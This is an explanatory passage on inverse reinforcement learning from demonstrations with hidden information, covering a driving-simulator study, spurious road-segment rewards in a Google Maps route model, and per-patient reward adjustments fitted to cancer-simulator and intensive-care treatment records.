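In *Modeling Preemptive Behaviors for Uncommon Hazardous Situations From Demonstrations* (2018), Parashar, Cosgun and colleagues put 24 people from the Honda Research Institute in a driving simulator. Each drove along a one-way or two-way street past a parked van or truck that either stood clear of the road or stuck out into it. A pedestrian walked out from behind the vehicle with a probability of 30%. The drivers had reason to be wary, because they had already met pedestrians coming out from behind vans in a practice run.

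Drivers reacted to the parked vehicle before they saw any pedestrian. Parashar and colleagues measured speed and position on the road, and found that the vehicle's size and position had a statistically significant effect on how people drove. On one-way streets, drivers began to steer away from the vehicle 36 to 40 metres before reaching it. On two-way streets, they waited until they were 13 to 16 metres away. The chance of a pedestrian was the same on both, so drivers probably waited because of oncoming traffic. A learner whose record left out the traffic would infer that drivers on two-way streets mind parked vehicles less.

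All but one of the drivers hit the hidden pedestrian at least once, so it is hard to infer from their caution how much they mind a collision. A driver's behaviour reveals only her estimate of the chance of a collision multiplied by the loss she attaches to it, as with Harold's walk to the library. If she thinks the chance is 3% and puts the loss at 1,000, she acts to avoid an average loss of 30. A learner that assumes she knows the true chance of 30% divides 30 by 0.3 and gets 100, a tenth of the real figure. Some drivers may also have cared less because nobody gets hurt in a simulator, which would look the same in the record as underestimating the risk.

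Parashar and colleagues used the range of paths their drivers took to limit where an automated car may steer, rather than inferring a reward. They objected to IRL because it assumes similar rewards behind all the demonstrations, whereas some of their drivers seemed to steer as little as possible and others kept well away from the vehicle. If the vehicle later stood against a fence, with no room for anyone to step out, those limits would still make the automated car swerve.

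### The gate in Nottingham

When a map error produces a spurious reward, we have a rare chance to check that reward against the real world. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) reports several such rewards in a route-planning model. Nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters are separate rewards for individual road segments. The model adds these to the rewards that a neural network predicts from features such as distance, surface and speed limit.

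In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is never closed. This error gave the road a large penalty, and the alternative was a long, narrow detour. The learner couldn't correct the map, so it added a large positive reward to the gated segment.

Suppose the map's penalty for a private road is equivalent to 20 minutes of driving. Drivers who know the gate is open choose routes as if there were no penalty, so adding a 20-minute bonus to that segment reproduces their choices perfectly. Presumably nobody in Nottingham enjoys driving through the gate, so the bonus does not reflect a real preference, just as the walker did not really like the sign. But the recommended routes still improve, because the bonus cancels the map's false penalty.

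Rewards for individual segments improved route predictions well beyond this one road. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, the neural network alone matched 46.3% of car trips exactly, and adding the segment rewards raised this to 50.3%. Some of that gain will reflect drivers' preferences, perhaps for a pleasant road, but we can't tell how much. Worldwide, the full model matched 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for travel times with hand-tuned penalties.

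The bonus is right only while the gate and the map stay as they are. If someone locks the gate, the penalty will be justified, but the bonus will still cancel it. If someone corrects the map, the penalty will disappear, and the bonus will make the planner send drivers out of their way to use the road. Barnes and colleagues don't let rewards rise above zero, so at worst the planner would treat the road as taking no time. Retraining on new trips should remove the error, but their evaluation could hardly have revealed it, because all the trips came from the same two weeks and few gates change in that time.

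In Spokane, the map had the opposite error. It showed a road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the learner gave that segment a large negative reward. If the city removes the posts, the planner will keep avoiding the road. The trips come from people using navigation, so few of them will take the road and show that it has reopened. A wrongly recommended road attracts drivers who will discover the problem, but if they reach a locked gate and turn back, their trips may also be missing from the data, because Barnes and colleagues discard trips that contain loops.

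A road in Syracuse is occasionally closed, and the alternative runs through back roads and parking lots. The hidden fact is whether the road is open, which changes from day to day like the traffic on the highway. Suppose the road saves 6 minutes when it is open and loses 15 when it is closed, which happens one day in 20. Recommending it every day saves 4.95 minutes on average, so a fixed reward does nearly as well as knowing each day whether the road is open, which would save 5.7. If the road were closed on half of all days, recommending it every day would lose 4.5 minutes on average.

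Barnes and colleagues found these examples by looking at the segments with the largest individual rewards. This is an easy way to find rewards that may not be preferences, since an extreme reward for one short stretch of road is more likely to reflect a fact about the road than a driver's taste, but someone still has to check the road itself. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will "inadvertently learn some rewards which do not reflect users' true latent preferences", but they attribute this to noisy and poorly chosen routes. The reward inferred from the Nottingham trips is false even though the drivers chose their routes well.

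### Treatments that look like mistakes

With medical records, it is usually too late to check what the doctors knew. In the blood-pressure example, ordinary IRL treats a quarter of the prescriptions as mistakes because the dataset omits the blood pressure that justifies them. A machine that maximises the inferred reward gives everyone treatment B, although patients with low blood pressure need treatment A. A machine that picks treatments at random, in the same proportions as the doctors, is right for 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of patients, although the doctors were right for all of them.

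Benac and colleagues treat each patient like one of the trips in their navigation tasks. After fitting and freezing the ordinary reward, they fit a set of adjustments z for each patient:

reward for patient n = shared reward(x,a) + Σ z(n,k,a) × exp( −|x − μₖ|² / 2σ² ), with the sum running over K centres.

Here x is the recorded state and a is the treatment. Each exponential is a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at its centre μₖ and falls towards 0 as the recorded state moves away from it, and σ sets how quickly it falls. An adjustment can therefore favour one treatment for one patient in one kind of situation. Benac and colleagues usually place the centres by clustering the recorded data, and can then move them during fitting.

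The second fit makes the recorded treatments more probable while keeping the adjustments small, measured mainly by the sum of their absolute values. The policy must also remain consistent with planning ahead for its rewards, and with all the adjustments set to zero, it must behave almost as it did after the first fit. Without these conditions, the learner could improve its match just by copying the doctors, and the size of the adjustments would mean nothing. The height of the bumps must also stay fixed, because a learner that could make the bumps enormous could make the adjustments tiny. Each adjustment counts once per patient, however many hours it affects, since one missing fact can explain many decisions.

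In the blood-pressure record, with one prescription per patient and a temperature of 1, the shared reward favours B by 1.10. To give the recorded treatment a probability of 90%, a patient who received B needs an adjustment of ln 9 − 1.10 = 1.10. A patient who received A needs ln 9 + 1.10 = 3.30, and with that adjustment treatment A no longer looks like a mistake. The average adjustment across patients is 1.65.

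### From simulated patients to intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method on navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and hospital records. "Match" in the table is the share of recorded actions that the model predicts correctly. For navigation, it covers only the places where the hidden fact matters.

| Task | What the learner could see | Match, ordinary IRL | Match, with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
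|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden fact | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden facts | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All but dormant tissue | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Dormant tissue, damaged tissue, month | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Month only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
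| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Hour and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Hour only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

One of the two tasks with two turns hides twice as many facts as the other. This difference shows in the size of the adjustments but not in ordinary IRL's match, which is almost equally bad in both tasks.

In the cancer simulator, a program decides each month, for up to 30 months, whether to give chemotherapy for a slow-growing brain tumour. Its reward favours shrinking the tumour and penalises a high drug concentration. The full state is the drug concentration, the amounts of growing, dormant and damaged tissue, and the month. The adjustments grew as Benac and colleagues hid more of the state from the learner. They were also largest where ordinary IRL did worst. When the learner saw only the month,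 this was around months 3, 9 and 22.

Benac and colleagues don't report a run in which the learner had all the information. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 0.54 is due to the missing measurement of dormant tissue, which was the weakest predictor of treatment, and how much is due to ordinary imperfections in the fit.

The intensive-care records come from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Benac and colleagues selected 1,684 admissions of adults whose mean arterial pressure had fallen to 65 mmHg or below. Each hour, a patient received a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), a dose of intravenous fluid, both, or neither. The fullest version of the record had 14 clinical measurements and the hour of the stay. With all of these, the adjustments raised the match from 63% to 89%.

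### What else could explain the better match

The doctors probably knew something the record left out, since no database contains everything a doctor notices at the bedside, but the better match doesn't prove it. The method fits each patient's adjustments to the same actions that it then tries to match. With 30 centres and four possible actions, it has 120 adjustments for a stay that contains about 59 hourly decisions on average. The penalty on their size keeps many of them near zero, but we should still expect a large improvement whatever the reason for the doctors' choices.

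After adjustment, the match was slightly lower with all the recorded features than with only the hour. The adjustments make up for almost anything the learner can't see, so their size is more informative than the final match. Adding features that barely predict treatment left the size almost unchanged, while adding all the recorded features reduced it by 59%. Benac and colleagues suggest treating large adjustments as a reason to collect better data, or to be careful about using the record to evaluate or train a treatment policy. They also note that a match of around 90% beats the 50 to 60% of the strongest earlier methods on this task. Ordinary IRL's 63% is the fairer comparison, unless those methods also fitted something to each individual stay.

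The remaining 5.63 has several possible explanations. The blood-pressure record, for example, could look the same even if blood pressure had no effect on the prescriptions. One doctor in four might prefer A and give it to every patient, or every doctor might make a mistake on a quarter of prescriptions. With one prescription per patient, either case would produce the same record and the same average adjustment of 1.65. Benac and colleagues attribute the 5.63 to missing information because they have chosen to trust the doctors.

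Longer records can help rule out random mistakes. Suppose each patient receives ten prescriptions while the recorded state stays the same. If the choice depends on a fixed hidden fact, all ten will be the same. If a quarter of prescriptions are independent mistakes, all ten will be the same for only 5.6% of patients. A doctor's habit is harder to rule out, because it would look like a hidden fact about the patient unless the record shows which doctor made each decision. With ten patients per doctor, habit would lead every doctor to treat all ten alike, while blood pressure would produce that pattern for only 5.6% of doctors. This assumes that patients are assigned to doctors at random, which would be false if a hospital sent its sickest patients to particular doctors.

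Benac and colleagues attribute the last 10% of unmatched actions to a "noisy and heterogeneous clinical setting". The same noise and differences between doctors could explain part of the 26 percentage points that the adjustments recovered.

Some of the missing information may be in the database. The learner's state does not include the treatment given in the previous hour. A vasopressor often runs for many hours, and a doctor deciding at noon knows what the patient was receiving at eleven. Adding the previous hour's treatment to the state would probably raise the match considerably. It could also bring back the brake light problem, because the learner might continue whatever treatment is already running without learning when to start or stop it.

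The method also assumes that the doctors had all the relevant information. Ordering a test isn't one of the four actions, so this record can't make doctors seem to like testing. But doctors sometimes give a small dose of fluid partly to see how the patient responds. If some of the recorded doses were given for this reason, the learner would treat the value of the information the doctors hoped to gain as part of the reward for giving fluid.

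A hospital could test for missing bedside information by showing only the recorded measurements to several doctors who never met the patient. If those doctors often disagree, differences in judgement could account for much of the gap. If they agree with one another but not with the treating doctor, that doctor may have seen something the record lacks or made a mistake. For new patients, the hospital could ask doctors to write down their reason before each treatment, then check whether adding those reasons to the record makes the adjustments smaller.
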